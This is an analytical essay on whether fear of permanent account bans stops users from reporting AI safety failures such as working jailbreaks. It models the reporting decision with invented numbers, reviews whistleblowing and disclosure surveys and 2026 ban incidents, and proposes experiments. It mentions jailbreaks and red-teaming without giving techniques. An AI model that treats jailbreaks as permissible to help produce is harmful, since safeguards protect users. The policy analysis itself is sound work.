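In its rules for contacting support, OpenAI welcomes reports of vulnerabilities or harmful content "made in good faith". But neither those rules nor its help page on account penalties offers immunity for violations that such a report reveals. The rules also forbid using support channels to direct "people or systems to bypass security controls". OpenAI presumably has attacks on its support desk in mind, but a user who pastes a working jailbreak into a support message, as a useful report might require, can't be sure that an automated check would distinguish the report from an attack.

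Google's November statement limits how much of an account a penalty can affect, but it doesn't address safety reports. AI companies make separate promises to security researchers who follow the conditions of a formal testing program, but the hobbyist with the jailbreak probably hadn't joined one.

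## Why the risk of a permanent ban can stop someone from reporting

A hobbyist who finds a jailbreak has little to gain from telling the company, because a fix won't improve the service for them. Reporting it could also put their account at risk, since a useful report has to include a chat that breaks the rules. Even a small chance of losing the account could outweigh the satisfaction of having helped.

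### A model of the decision

The model below is an original illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has fitted it to real users. It assumes that a user reports a failure only when

B > c + q × L

B is the benefit the user personally expects from reporting, and c is the value of the time and effort it takes. The user believes the report has a probability q of leading to a sanction, and L is the loss they would suffer from that sanction.

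To work out L, let v be how much better off the user is each month with this service than with the best rival, after subtracting the price of each. Let d be the monthly discount factor, which converts next month's value into today's. If d is 0.99, $100 next month counts as $99 now, partly because people prefer money sooner and partly because the user might have dropped the service anyway. With a permanent ban, the user loses v + vd + vd² + …, which sums to v/(1 − d). With a ban of T months, the user loses v(1 − d^T)/(1 − d).

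Suppose a freelance programmer bills $100 an hour and would lose two hours of work a month by switching to a rival, so v is $200. They expect reporting to bring a benefit of $20 and take $5 worth of effort. They will report as long as the expected loss, q × L, stays below $15.

If an appeal restores the account after T months with probability r, and the ban is otherwise permanent, L becomes v(1 − r × d^T)/(1 − d). The table shows how high q can go before the programmer stops reporting.

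| Penalty the programmer expects | Loss (L) | Reports only if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban, no way back | $20,000 | 0.075% |
| Ban with a 50% chance of reinstatement after one month | $10,100 | 0.15% |
| Ban with a 90% chance of reinstatement after one month | $2,180 | 0.69% |
| Ban with a 99% chance of reinstatement after one month | $398 | 3.8% |
| One-month ban | $200 | 7.5% |

About a 1 in 1,300 chance of a permanent ban is enough to stop the programmer from reporting, compared with about a 1 in 13 chance if the ban lasts one month.

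An appeal that works half the time barely helps. Even at 90 percent, the remaining chance of permanent loss makes up $2,000 of the $2,180. Speed matters much less in this example: if reinstatement took six months instead of one, the 90 percent threshold would fall only from 0.69 to 0.49 percent. (The model treats every month as equally valuable. Someone with a deadline tomorrow would care a lot more about speed.)

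The $20,000 figure depends heavily on the discount factor. AI services change so quickly that a user might expect to switch to another within a year or two anyway. If d is 0.95, a permanent ban costs $4,000 and the threshold rises to about 0.38 percent, still a twentieth of the threshold for a one-month ban.

The formula also leaves out anything a user loses all at once. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* collected unverified complaints from November 2026, some about Pro subscriptions that cost $200 a month. The subscription price is a poor guide to v, because a banned user stops paying it. Some account holders said they could no longer reach their saved chats and memories. Losing years of saved work could add a lot to L.

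### When the report is the evidence

Users have the most reason to fear a sanction when their report shows that they broke a rule. People who report false negatives can rarely avoid showing this. Researchers, for example, usually have to make a model give a dangerous answer to demonstrate that it will. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), a proposal to protect independent researchers, calls for this protection to cover "all undesirable generations currently prohibited by the usage policy".

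The patient whose blood test question went to a weaker model can send the whole chat without embarrassment. The hobbyist who does the same would be admitting to jailbreaking the model, because that chat contains a working jailbreak and several dangerous answers.

Keeping quiet protects the hobbyist only if the company hasn't already noticed the dangerous answer. They have good reason to think it hasn't, because the filter didn't trigger. The more completely a safeguard fails, the less likely the company is to notice, and the safer it is for the user to say nothing. By contrast, someone who assumes that the company sees everything has little to lose by reporting, and may even hope that owning up will count in their favor.

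Unclear rules raise q even for people who have done nothing wrong. On October 23, 2026, OpenAI deactivated the account of a security researcher who posts as @log4j, citing "Cyber Abuse". The account held about $500 in credit. The researcher said they had only been reverse engineering their own devices, including a Samsung television. Reverse engineering means working out how a product's software functions without its source code.

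Eleven days later, OpenAI restored the account, apologized, and wrote that it had "incorrectly deactivated" it, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language article *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026). During those eleven days, an OpenAI researcher known as roon said that the blocks were mostly accidental because the boundary was hard to draw, and that OpenAI had never prohibited reverse engineering with Codex, its coding agent. Puri (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* that Claude Code also restricted some of this work.

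An 11-day ban would cost the freelance programmer about $73, which is not much of a deterrent. But on October 23, @log4j had no way of knowing that the ban would last 11 days. OpenAI reversed it after a public controversy that a less well-known user might not have been able to start.

OpenAI didn't ban @log4j for reporting a safety failure, but the case shows that even an expert can believe OpenAI allows an ordinary kind of security work that its enforcement system treats as a violation. A less experienced user with a strange chat to report is even less likely to guess correctly what OpenAI allows. @log4j had described the television project in public two days before the ban. 凤凰网 suggests that the attention contributed to the ban, though the work itself could just as easily have triggered a filter. Other users saw only that @log4j talked about the project and then lost the account.

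Written promises can leave just as much doubt. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* criticizes Meta and Anthropic for reserving the right, as of 2024, to decide at their "sole discretion" whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Even researchers who are confident they acted in good faith have to guess whether the company will agree.

Since q is a belief, a company's mistakes in one area can raise it in another. Google said its mistaken lockout of a developer in November 2026 had nothing to do with AI use. By then the story had gone viral and, as Sharma reports, other developers were asking whether it was safe to use Gemini from their main Google account. They were worried about both the likelihood of a lockout and how much they would lose. Google responded by expanding text-message verification so more people could recover suspended accounts themselves, which should reduce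 both worries a little.

### Who stays quiet

A casual user who would be only $5 a month worse off with a rival service would lose $500 from a permanent ban. If their benefit and effort from reporting are the same as the programmer's, they report as long as q is below 3 percent. If both believe the risk is 1 percent, the casual user reports and the programmer doesn't.

The risk of a permanent ban can deter the people whose reports would be most useful. People who use a service all day run into more of its failures, and experts can often explain what went wrong. If a company's heaviest users stay silent for fear of a ban, it may still receive plenty of reports and mistake them for a fair sample.

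Heavy users also gain more from some corrections. A false positive that interrupts the programmer's work every week might cost them $300 over the following months. If they think a complaint has a one-in-three chance of getting it fixed, the expected benefit rises to $100 and the threshold to about 0.48 percent, which is over six times higher than before but still less than one chance in 200. When the failure is a false negative, the reporter usually gains nothing from a fix, so experts who find missed harms are the most likely to keep quiet.

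Most of the benefit of a report goes to other people. Suppose the programmer's report would lead to a filter improvement worth $1 to each of 10,000 users. A 0.1 percent risk of a permanent ban has an expected cost of $20, and the effort of reporting adds $5. The programmer's personal benefit is $20, so reporting would leave them $5 worse off. They therefore stay silent, and the other users lose a total of $10,000 in benefits.

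The company could close that gap with a reward slightly above $5. But if the programmer believed the risk of a permanent ban was 1 percent, the reward would have to exceed $185. Paying people to accept that risk quickly becomes more expensive than reducing it.

### Why a low number of complaints proves little

Suppose a company receives ten complaints in a week about wrongly blocked questions. It might have blocked 100 people by mistake, one in ten of whom complained, or 10,000, one in a thousand of whom complained. The company can't tell which from the complaints alone.

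The trend in complaints can be just as misleading. If the company starts banning people more aggressively and complaints fall to five, the filter may have improved, or users may have become more afraid to report. A manager who judges the filter by the number of complaints would conclude that it had improved in either case.

The company can check for false positives by having experts review a sample of the requests it blocked. It has no similar list of false negatives, so it most needs user reports about those, and a shortage of such reports is the hardest to interpret.

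The economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel analyze a related problem in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*. In their model, an official relies on a witness to decide when to intervene against a wrongdoer, who threatens to retaliate against the witness if the official intervenes. If the official acts only after a report, every intervention reveals that the witness talked, so the wrongdoer can punish the witness specifically for reporting. An official who responds too readily to reports may therefore stop receiving any, and a lack of reports can mean either that there is no wrongdoing or that the threat has kept the witness quiet.

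The model fits best when one user reports another. When OpenAI tells the owner of a shared ChatGPT conversation that it has acted on a report, an owner who sent the link to only one friend can guess who reported it. The friend may foresee this and decide not to report it.

It fits the hobbyist less well. The company that receives the report also controls the hobbyist's account, so it already knows who sent the report. Disguising how it responds to individual reports would therefore not protect the hobbyist from the company. Instead, someone outside the enforcement team would have to receive the report, or the company would have to make a binding promise not to use it as evidence.

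A company could estimate how many reports the fear of a ban prevents by promising a randomly chosen group of users that it won't ban them for anything a report reveals, then comparing their reports with everyone else's. If the protected group reported genuine failures much more often, the earlier lack of reports was not evidence that the safeguard worked.

### Penalties that deter harmless conduct

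Louis Kaplow, a law professor at Harvard, uses a similar calculation to work out how much evidence an enforcer should require before punishing someone. Kaplow, in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*, considers people who could do something harmless that is worth b to them. An enforcer examines a share π of these acts and, with probability p_B, mistakenly imposes a sanction s. People go ahead only if

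b > π × p_B × s

This is the same as the programmer's decision, except that it leaves out the effort, with π × p_B in place of q and s in place of L. Kaplow's examples include doctors who avoid high-risk patients for fear of mistaken malpractice liability, and businesses that avoid promotional prices for fear of antitrust law.

Earlier models mostly ignored these people. In those models, mistaken punishments did damage only by making it less worthwhile to obey the rules. Kaplow's enforcer also has to count the harmless acts that never happen. A laxer standard of evidence deters some offenders and frightens off some harmless people, and the best standard balances the two:

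f_H × (h − b_H) = γ × p_B′ × f_B × b_B

On the left, f_H measures how many would-be offenders are close to changing their minds, h is the harm each would cause, and b_H is what each would gain. On the right, f_B measures how many people are close to giving up a harmless act, and b_B is what the act is worth to them. The symbol γ is how common opportunities for harmless acts are compared with opportunities for harmful ones, and p_B′ is how quickly mistaken punishments increase as the enforcer catches more offenders.

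Kaplow's harmless acts benefit only the people who do them, but most of the value of a safety report goes to other users. If a report is worth e to them, the last term in the formula should be b_B + e. In the programmer's case, e is $10,000, far more than the few dollars at stake for the programmer, which is a reason to require much stronger evidence before punishing someone. The harm on the left side of the formula can also be enormous. A company that thinks a user might be developing a biological weapon has reason to act on weaker evidence, even if doing so frightens some innocent biologists.

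Kaplow points out that the risk of chilling harmless conduct can be a reason to use the most severe penalty available, because the enforcer can then demand much stronger proof and still deter offenders. An AI company could keep its permanent bans but impose them only on overwhelming evidence. That would help the patient and the owner of the television, but not the hobbyist, whose report is itself overwhelming evidence. To protect people in the hobbyist's position, the company has to decide how it will treat violations revealed by a report, however high its standard of proof.

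One severe penalty for every offense can backfire because people choose how serious an offense to commit, as the economist George Stigler explains in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974). A $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction deters people about as much as a certain loss of $100, so raising the fine looks like a cheap substitute for catching more offenders. But if a thief loses a hand for stealing $5, Stigler writes, the thief might as well take $5,000. Preventing this requires what he calls marginal deterrence, an extra penalty that discourages someone from doing something worse.

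Suppose a company permanently bans anyone it catches jailbreaking. A hobbyist who has already got past the filter then faces the same penalty for stopping after one prompt as for collecting dangerous answers all evening. Only reporting the flaw to the company makes getting caught much more likely. A lighter penalty for people who stop and report would give the hobbyist a reason to come forward.

Stigler also treats choosing a penalty as a statistical inference problem, in which the enforcer estimates from past behavior how likely someone is to offend again. He considers heavy penalties unnecessary for first-time offenders, who may have broken the rule almost by accident. A voluntary report ought to lower the estimate further, because people who plan to exploit a jailbreak don't usually ask the company to fix it. The report isn't conclusive evidence, since someone could report one jailbreak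 to look innocent and keep a better one.

Later work supports leniency for the mildest violations. *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law* (Mookherjee and Png, 1994) studies an enforcer who monitors every level of an activity at the same rate but can punish each level differently, roughly as an AI company does when it monitors all its users with one filter. The paper concludes that some very minor acts should be legal. By that reasoning, a company might permit a single jailbreak attempt on a harmless topic. The model doesn't include reporting, and adding it would strengthen the case for leniency.

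### Users who can leave

A ban hurts less if a rival is nearly as good. If the programmer would be only $20 a month worse off elsewhere, a permanent ban costs $2,000 and the threshold rises to 0.75 percent. If the rival is equally good and the account stores nothing of value, L is zero and the ban is no threat.

But a good rival also gives people less reason to complain. The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) distinguishes between customers leaving a declining product, which he called exit, and complaining about it, which he called voice. A user who can switch in five minutes gains little from getting a filter fixed, so B falls along with L. In theory, a good rival could either increase or reduce the number of reports.

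*Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior*, by Beard, Macher and Mayo, reaches the same ambiguous answer in theory, but its data on complaints about local telephone service considerably support Hirschman's conjecture that people rely less on complaining as competition increases. Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017), in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, developed a model in which complaints are more likely in concentrated markets, and tested it on tweets to major US airlines. Phone customers and airline passengers don't normally risk losing the service by complaining, so these studies are evidence about B, not about fear. But they suggest that competition won't automatically bring AI companies more reports.

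Some researchers whom Codex and Claude Code blocked have begun switching to open-weight models, which they can download and run on their own computers, according to *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering*, a VPNLab article summarizing reporting by 404 Media. These researchers study the data that gadgets send back to their makers. Once they switch, they no longer have to worry about a ban. But OpenAI and Anthropic no longer see the requests their filters would have blocked, and they learn much less from a canceled subscription than from a complaint.

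### Misuse and false reports

Severe penalties deter some misuse, and a company that abandoned them could make its service more attractive to people who want to cause harm. But how well a permanent ban deters someone depends on how much they would lose with the account. Someone who signs up with a new email address for each attack loses almost nothing when the company closes one account, while a freelancer with years of saved work loses a great deal. Identity checks reduce this difference by making it harder for banned users to return.

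Besides deterrence, permanent bans are meant to keep dangerous people away from the model. That is a strong reason to ban someone who repeatedly asks for help with a planned attack, but a much weaker reason to ban a hobbyist who asks the company to close a loophole.

In *The Cost of Antitrust Deterrence*, Block and Sidak point out that prosecutors and judges sometimes mistake healthy competition for illegal price fixing. They conclude that, because of these errors, society shouldn't threaten price fixers with extreme penalties that it has very little chance of imposing. AI companies also confuse harmless and harmful conduct that looks alike, as OpenAI did with the television.

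The threat of a ban could also discourage junk reports, but a milder penalty may do this better. Suppose an honest reporter has a 0.1 percent chance of being punished by mistake, a liar has a 10 percent chance of being punished, and each would gain $15 from reporting after accounting for the effort. If both value their accounts as the programmer does, a permanent ban has an expected cost of $20 for the honest person and $2,000 for the liar, so neither reports. With a one-month ban, the expected costs fall to 20 cents and $20, so only the honest person reports. Deterring a liar who would gain $100 by getting a competitor's account closed would take a longer ban. Six months would be enough, with an expected cost of about $117 for the liar and a little over $1 for the honest reporter.

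Severe penalties for the accused can also make reports less informative. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models a person who could abuse several victims, each of whom decides whether to report. When the punishment is large compared with what the abuser gains, each victim's decision depends heavily on whether the others will report. Their reports can then become almost uninformative about what happened, and abuse becomes common. A smaller punishment is one of the remedies the model supports. This is a reason to be cautious about severe penalties when users report one another for conduct the company can't see, but it matters much less when the company can check the accusation against a chat log.

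### Anger and inattention

People also complain when they have nothing material to gain. The satisfaction of telling a company that its filter is absurd is part of B, and it could be worth a lot to a furious user. If it is worth $200 to the programmer, they will accept almost a 1 percent risk of a permanent ban. The many complaints about Fable 5's biology filter are easy to explain this way.

People who report out of anger mostly report false positives. A filter that blocks the word "cancer" annoys an immunologist every day, but few people get angry because a jailbreak worked. A company that constantly hears that its filters are too strict, and hardly ever that they are too loose, may be learning which error makes people angrier rather than which is more common.

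Users who have already lost their accounts also have less to fear. Once OpenAI had banned @log4j, further complaints could hardly make things worse. Public complaints about bans may therefore come disproportionately from people who no longer have an account to lose, while users in good standing who have had similar experiences stay quiet.

Many users never think about bans. For them q is effectively zero, and whether they report depends on how much effort it takes and whether they can find the right form. No one compares a 0.075 percent risk with a 0.15 percent risk before clicking thumbs-down. People often treat a tiny risk as no risk until a viral story makes it feel large.

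If most users are like this, removing permanent bans would hardly change the total number of reports, but it could change which failures the company learns about. Security researchers and other heavy users are the most likely to know the rules, follow stories about bans and depend on their accounts. They are also the most likely to find a serious jailbreak. Ten more reports from them could help the company more than a thousand more thumbs-down clicks.

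## How much fear of reprisal suppresses reporting

The best data on fear of reprisal come from years of surveys of employees and software security researchers. Both groups can lose more than most AI users, because an employee who reports misconduct could be fired and a researcher who reports a security flaw could be sued.

### Workplace surveys

The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI, 2025) surveyed more than 2,800 employees of companies in the United States. In 2023, 46 percent of them had observed misconduct. Of those witnesses, 64 percent reported it and 36 percent did not. Of those who reported it, 49 percent perceived retaliation.

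Employees can perceive retaliation where there was none. An employee who gets a poor review a month after complaining may blame the complaint when the manager had other reasons. But coworkers who hear the story, true or not, will take it into account when deciding whether to report something themselves.

Perceived retaliation fell between 2020 and 2023, but reporting also fell, from 71 to 64 percent. A few years earlier, ECI's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018) found that retaliation had doubled since 2013, from 22 to 44 percent, while reporting had risen to a record 69 percent. If fear of retaliation were the main thing holding people back, reporting should have risen when retaliation fell and fallen when it rose.

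This doesn't show that fear is harmless. If frightened employees stop reporting, those who still report may be the ones with the least to fear, and fewer of them will face retaliation. A falling retaliation rate could therefore mean that a company has become safer or that its most exposed employees have stopped reporting. The trend is also uncertain, because ECI's 2025 release puts reporting in 2017 at 75 percent, not 69. The newer figure covers only for-profit companies, which may explain the difference.

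Ethisphere, a firm that advises companies on compliance, has a much larger sample. Its *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025) draws on more than 1.2 million employee responses from 98 companies in 58 countries, and finds that half of the employees who witness misconduct don't report it. Ethisphere's *When Retaliation Silences Speak-Up Culture* reports that more than 85 percent of employees say they would report misconduct, but fewer than half of those who see it do. Ethisphere says the primary reason employees don't report is fear of retaliation, and another big one is doubt that the company will hold wrongdoers accountable.

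Outten & Golden, a law firm with a whistleblower practice, notes in its comment on the 2025 data that 59 percent of respondents who would not report misconduct cited fear of retaliation.

Combining that figure with ECI's gives a rough idea of fear's possible effect on reporting. If 36 percent of witnesses stay silent and 59 percent of those are afraid, about 21 percent of all witnesses are both silent and afraid. If all of them spoke up once the fear was gone, reporting would rise from 64 to 85 percent.

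This estimate is probably too high. The two numbers come from different samples, and the 59 percent includes people who were only predicting their behavior. Many frightened people also have another reason to stay silent, such as expecting the company to do nothing. Some people may say they were afraid because it is a more respectable excuse than not caring. Ethisphere and Outten & Golden both sell services to people with this problem, so neither has much reason to understate it.

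Employees mostly report what somebody else did, while a hobbyist who reports a jailbreak would be admitting to breaking the rules. Fear could well silence a larger share of these hobbyists than of employees who witness misconduct. But hobbyists don't work for the AI company, so they wouldn't have to face an angry boss there every day.

### Security researchers and the threat of lawsuits

Security researchers are a closer match because they often find flaws by doing things the software's maker has forbidden. In 2015 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) brought together companies, researchers and civil liberties groups to study how people report software flaws. One of their working groups surveyed 414 researchers, about half of them in the United States and the rest in 50 other countries. About 17 percent described themselves as "accidental finders", much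 like the hobbyist.

In the NTIA Awareness and Adoption Group's *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*, 60 percent of the researchers surveyed cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a company to disclose a flaw. Yet 92 percent said they generally coordinated with the company, directly or through a third party. Another 4 percent typically went public, and 4 percent, about 17 people, typically told nobody. The group concluded that fear of legal action "is not a barrier per se", though it may lead researchers to act differently than they normally would.

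The gap between 60 percent and 4 percent is a good reason to distrust any survey that only asks people whether they are afraid, because many people are afraid and report anyway.

But 4 percent probably underestimates how many researchers stay silent out of fear. The working group recruited people through the press, social media and personal contacts, and expected its sample to lean toward those who had already dealt with disclosure. A researcher who quit after one threatening letter had less reason to fill in the form. The figure also misses occasional silence, because it covers only what researchers "typically" do. Someone who reports nine flaws but withholds a tenth, because finding it meant breaking into a live system, still counts as a person who reports. The withheld flaw is also the one most similar to the hobbyist's jailbreak.

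Many researchers also complained that companies didn't answer. Ninety-five percent expected a company to tell them when it had fixed the flaw, but only 58 percent had received such a notice. More than a quarter had published a flaw because the company missed a deadline for responding. An AI company that removed every threat of reprisal but didn't answer reports would probably still lose some, or see them posted on social media.

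Fear of reprisal has some basis. In *Under Pressure* (2026), a survey of security researchers and journalists, 69 percent said that they or their employer had faced threats of legal action, such as a lawsuit or arrest. The figure includes journalists and threats against employers, so it isn't the rate for individual researchers. Still, 74 percent of the researchers put their names on their published work, which suggests that many think the credit is worth the risk.

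For professionals, the career benefits of finding flaws can outweigh even the threat of a lawsuit, but hobbyists can't expect those benefits.

### What people read after the Snowden leaks

Web traffic shows how people behaved without depending, as surveys do, on what they are willing to admit about their fears. In June 2013, news stories based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting phone records and monitoring online communications on a huge scale. Penney's *Chilling Effects* used the revelations as a natural experiment. If surveillance frightens people away from lawful reading, views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism should have fallen after the stories appeared.

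Penney used an interrupted time series to compare traffic to such articles on English Wikipedia before and after the leaks, with data from January 2012 to August 2014. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary from the research group where Penney was a fellow, reports a drop of nearly 30 percent. Traffic fell further for the topics that survey respondents considered especially sensitive.

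Nobody had punished these Wikipedia readers, and reading an encyclopedia is legal. Fear would also explain the larger drop for sensitive topics, whereas a general decline in Wikipedia's popularity would have affected every article.

The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 could have raised interest in terrorism shortly before the leaks, so part of the drop may have been interest returning to normal. Data starting in January 2012 makes this easier to check, but a study of one date can't rule out every other explanation.

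Other researchers found smaller effects. Penney recounts that Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker measured a 5 percent fall in Google searches for certain privacy-sensitive terms. Their data ended in December 2013, and some users may have switched to another search engine. Sören Preibusch looked at Bing searches and at use of Tor, a browser that hides its users' identity, and found that people changed their behavior right after the leaks but the change "faded quickly". In an experiment, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert found little evidence that the risk of embarrassing exposure online deterred people, though their participants were partly self-selected.

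The estimates therefore run from almost nothing to nearly 30 percent, and they concern reading and searching, not reporting.

Penney's method would transfer well, though. An AI company could count the safety reports it received in the weeks before and after a widely publicized ban. It could compare reports that incriminate the sender, such as those describing a jailbreak they used, with harmless ones, such as those about a blood test question that was wrongly blocked. If the incriminating reports fell much further, fear would be a likely cause. Outsiders can't run this test because only the companies have the data. OpenAI and Google each had a suitable date for it in 2026.

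### OpenAI's mistaken suspensions

On its status page, OpenAI blamed the wrongful suspensions of June 2026 on "an issue", but didn't identify it or say how many accounts were affected. Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a timestamped copy of the updates, shows that OpenAI began investigating at 1:26 PM on June 5 and declared its services recovered at 4:09 PM, but was still finding more affected users at 9:19 PM. It closed the incident at 6:16 the next morning.

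The users didn't know that OpenAI had made a mistake. Its email said it had banned their accounts "because recent activity violated our Terms and Usage Policies", but didn't name the activity, so they tried to work out what it was. In *Codex Account Just Got Banned*, alexc1986 wondered whether the cause was having one account for personal use and another for business, and mentioned stress-testing some apps. Another user in the thread listed possible offenses, including account sharing, automation, jailbreaks and VPNs, and denied them all. In *OpenAI False Ban on June 7, Appeal Denied on June 9*, someone guessed that OpenAI had targeted people who exceeded their usage limits in Codex.

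These guesses were all wrong for the accounts that OpenAI restored with an apology, because those users had committed no offense. The users in alexc1986's thread began to suspect this when they compared their experiences. One wrote that several people getting the same email at the same time couldn't be a coincidence. A user who is banned alone can't make that comparison and may keep believing that a stress test or a second account caused the ban.

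OpenAI's apology didn't fix everything. One user regained access but found that their paid Pro account had become a free one. Another, who paid $200 a month, planned to cancel even if OpenAI reversed the ban. In *Account Suspension Appeal*, Kanon0917, a student, described being locked out for days during the same incident. The account held the student's debugging threads, experiment notes and paper outlines. Other people already had their accounts back. OpenAI's staff eventually moved the case to a private support ticket.

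In the angriest post, *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a user who had appealed immediately and lost concluded that everyone who waited had been restored while people who appealed early were stuck. OpenAI's support staff later replied that the company had banned this account a day before the mass suspension and that a specialized team had reviewed the case manually. If that is right, appealing early did not affect the outcome. But anyone who read only the first post would have come away believing that writing to OpenAI promptly can make things worse, and that belief can discourage reporting just as much if it is false.

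Users were also left to guess why OpenAI closed their accounts in November. OpenAI's support account told them how to appeal but gave no reason for the bans, according to *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026), a November 8 report in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻. *ChatGPT is deactivating accounts without warning, even $200 Pro subscribers* (2026), an article on the VPN review site VPNLab, describes a banned user who belonged to OpenAI's access program for cybersecurity specialists and protected their login with a physical security key. That user suspected that their VPN had caused the ban. Another user said OpenAI had rejected a detailed second appeal in about a minute.

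机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), from a Chinese AI news outlet, collected the theories in circulation:

- OpenAI was going after people who resold API credits or used its models' outputs to train competing ones.
- It was enforcing new limits on how many paid accounts could share a device or payment card.
- It was clearing out violators before new usage policies took effect on November 20.
- It wanted to free up computing power before releasing a new model.
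- A manager who had just arrived from Anthropic had brought that company's fondness for bans along. (This one was a joke.)

机器之心 considered the first few more plausible than the rest, but stressed that all of them were speculation.

None of these theories involves OpenAI punishing people for reporting a safety failure, which is some evidence that users don't readily see an unexplained ban as retaliation. Mostly they suspect that they broke a rule, or that the company found it convenient to get rid of them. But someone who has a jailbreak knows they broke a rule, and may be afraid to report it after seeing OpenAI ban people who can't work out which rule they broke.

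### The Google account that frightened other developers

In the Google episode, fear spread to people who hadn't been banned. On November 28, 2026, a developer named Noah posted a screenshot of his disabled Google account, and millions of people saw it. According to Sharma, Antigravity had blocked him from using its models until he completed an identity check, and Google disabled the account while he was trying to complete it. It was a secondary account, and Google restored it within a day.

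By then Steve Ruiz, who founded the drawing-software company tldraw, had written that he was "actually terrified of using my gemini sub". Steve Yegge, a well-known programmer, had said it would be months before he considered using a Google model again. Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, had objected that Google could ban him without warning or due process from an account he valued more than any utility account. Sharma doesn't report that any of the three had lost an account.

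A second complaint, from another developer, Ed Andersen, made the story worse. He had tried to pay for fried chicken with his Android phone. He wrote that Google froze his payments account, which stopped his advertising income and suspended his YouTube channel from the program that pays creators. He decided not to use Gemini or Google's cloud services until Google had fixed the problems. Andersen never said that he had lost his whole Google account, but people missed this as the post spread. Elon Musk reacted by writing about people who can't buy food because Google "randomly" suspended their account.

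Google first denied on November 30 that AI use had played any part in the ban. By then, developers had had two days to conclude that it had. Their conclusion was reasonable because the ban had arrived during an identity check for an AI product, and Google had disabled customers' access to AI tools for violating its terms earlier in the year. One customer in *Antigravity / Gemini Code Assist Disabled (403 ToS Violation)* described a suspension that began in early March and was still in place in April after several appeals.

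The developers were afraid to use Gemini but showed no fear of complaining about it under their own names to huge audiences. If they stay away, Google will lose their safety reports because they stopped using Gemini rather than because they were afraid to report.

Some developers suggested trying new Gemini models from a spare Google account. This could increase the number of reports, since people would worry less about losing a spare account. But Google would then know less about who was reporting, and might reasonably trust them less.

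It is also unclear how many of these people did what they said they would. Employees surveyed by Ethisphere said they would report far more often than they did, and angry customers may likewise threaten to quit more often than they do. Google could check whether developers used Gemini less in December and whether those who stayed sent fewer reports.

### An experiment that would measure the effect

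None of these episodes comes with a count of reports that users decided not to send. The randomized promise suggested earlier could provide one, and with a few more groups it could also separate the fear of permanent loss from the fear of any penalty at all. A company would divide users at random into four groups:

- People in the control group get no message.
- People in the reminder group get a note explaining how to report a safety failure.
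- People in the capped group get the same note, with a promise that nothing in a report will cost them more than a 30-day suspension.
- People in the protected group get the note with a promise of no penalty for anything the report reveals.

The reminder group accounts for the reports that any message about reporting will prompt. If the capped group sends more reports than the reminder group, the permanence of bans suppresses reporting. If the protected group sends more still, even a temporary penalty deters reports.

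A promise of immunity might attract junk reports, so reviewers should count only genuine failures that the company hadn't already found, without knowing which group each report came from. The company would also have to check whether protected users start jailbreaking the model more often without reporting more, which would mean they are treating the promise as permission to misuse the model. It could leave out the promise for dangerous subjects such as biological weapons.

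The main practical problem is that useful reports are rare. Suppose 2 in every 1,000 users normally report a genuine failure during the experiment, and the promise raises that to 2.4. Each group would need about 215,000 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. That is easy for a large AI company. But if only 1 user in 100,000 would normally report a jailbreak of their own, detecting even a doubling would take about 2.4 million people per group. The company would do better to concentrate on security researchers and other heavy users.

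Users also have to believe the promise. Outten & Golden notes that more than a fifth of employees who know about their employer's policy against retaliation doubt that the employer will enforce it. If the protected group behaves like everyone else, fear may not matter, or users may have assumed the promise was worthless. A short follow-up question would help distinguish these explanations. One screenshot on social media could also reveal the promise to every other group. The company could reduce that risk by assigning whole workplaces to the same group and keeping the experiment short.

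Outside researchers could run a smaller version without any company's help. They would pay volunteers to use a chatbot that guards a harmless secret phrase, forbid them to trick it into revealing the phrase, and design it so that the trick sometimes works. Volunteers who succeeded would then choose whether to report it. Some would know that a report could cost them the rest of their pay, and others would have a written guarantee that it couldn't. If 20 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second reported the failure, about 290 successful rule-breakers in each group would be enough to detect the difference. Researchers would learn little about how a freelancer with years of saved work in one account would act, since they couldn't ethically threaten anyone with such a loss.

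## Warnings, temporary suspensions and probation

A company can punish users who break its rules without permanently banning them for a first offense. Large online platforms usually begin with a warning and increase the penalty for repeat violations. OpenAI and Anthropic also warn and suspend users, but they don't publish how many violations lead to which penalty, so most of the evidence on graduated penalties comes from social media.

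### How strikes work

YouTube publishes its full scale of penalties. A creator's first violation typically brings only a warning. The second brings a strike, which stops the creator from uploading videos, streaming or posting for a week. A second strike within 90 days brings a two-week suspension, and a third within the same period can end the channel permanently. Each strike expires after 90 days. A single case of severe abuse can end a channel without any warning.

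YouTube emails the creator to explain what it removed, which policy the content violated and what the creator can do next. YouTube can then see whether the creator breaks the rule again after learning about it, which it couldn't do if it had banned them. During a freeze, the creator can still log in and appeal to tell YouTube that it made a mistake.

If an AI company used this scale, a hobbyist with a clean record who reported a jailbreak would usually risk no more than a warning. Even a one-week suspension would cost the freelance programmer from the earlier example less than $50, compared with $20,000 for a permanent ban. But a user who already had two strikes would risk losing the account by reporting. People who often test filters are the most likely to have strikes, so a company that counts every test as a violation could still deter some of its best sources from reporting.

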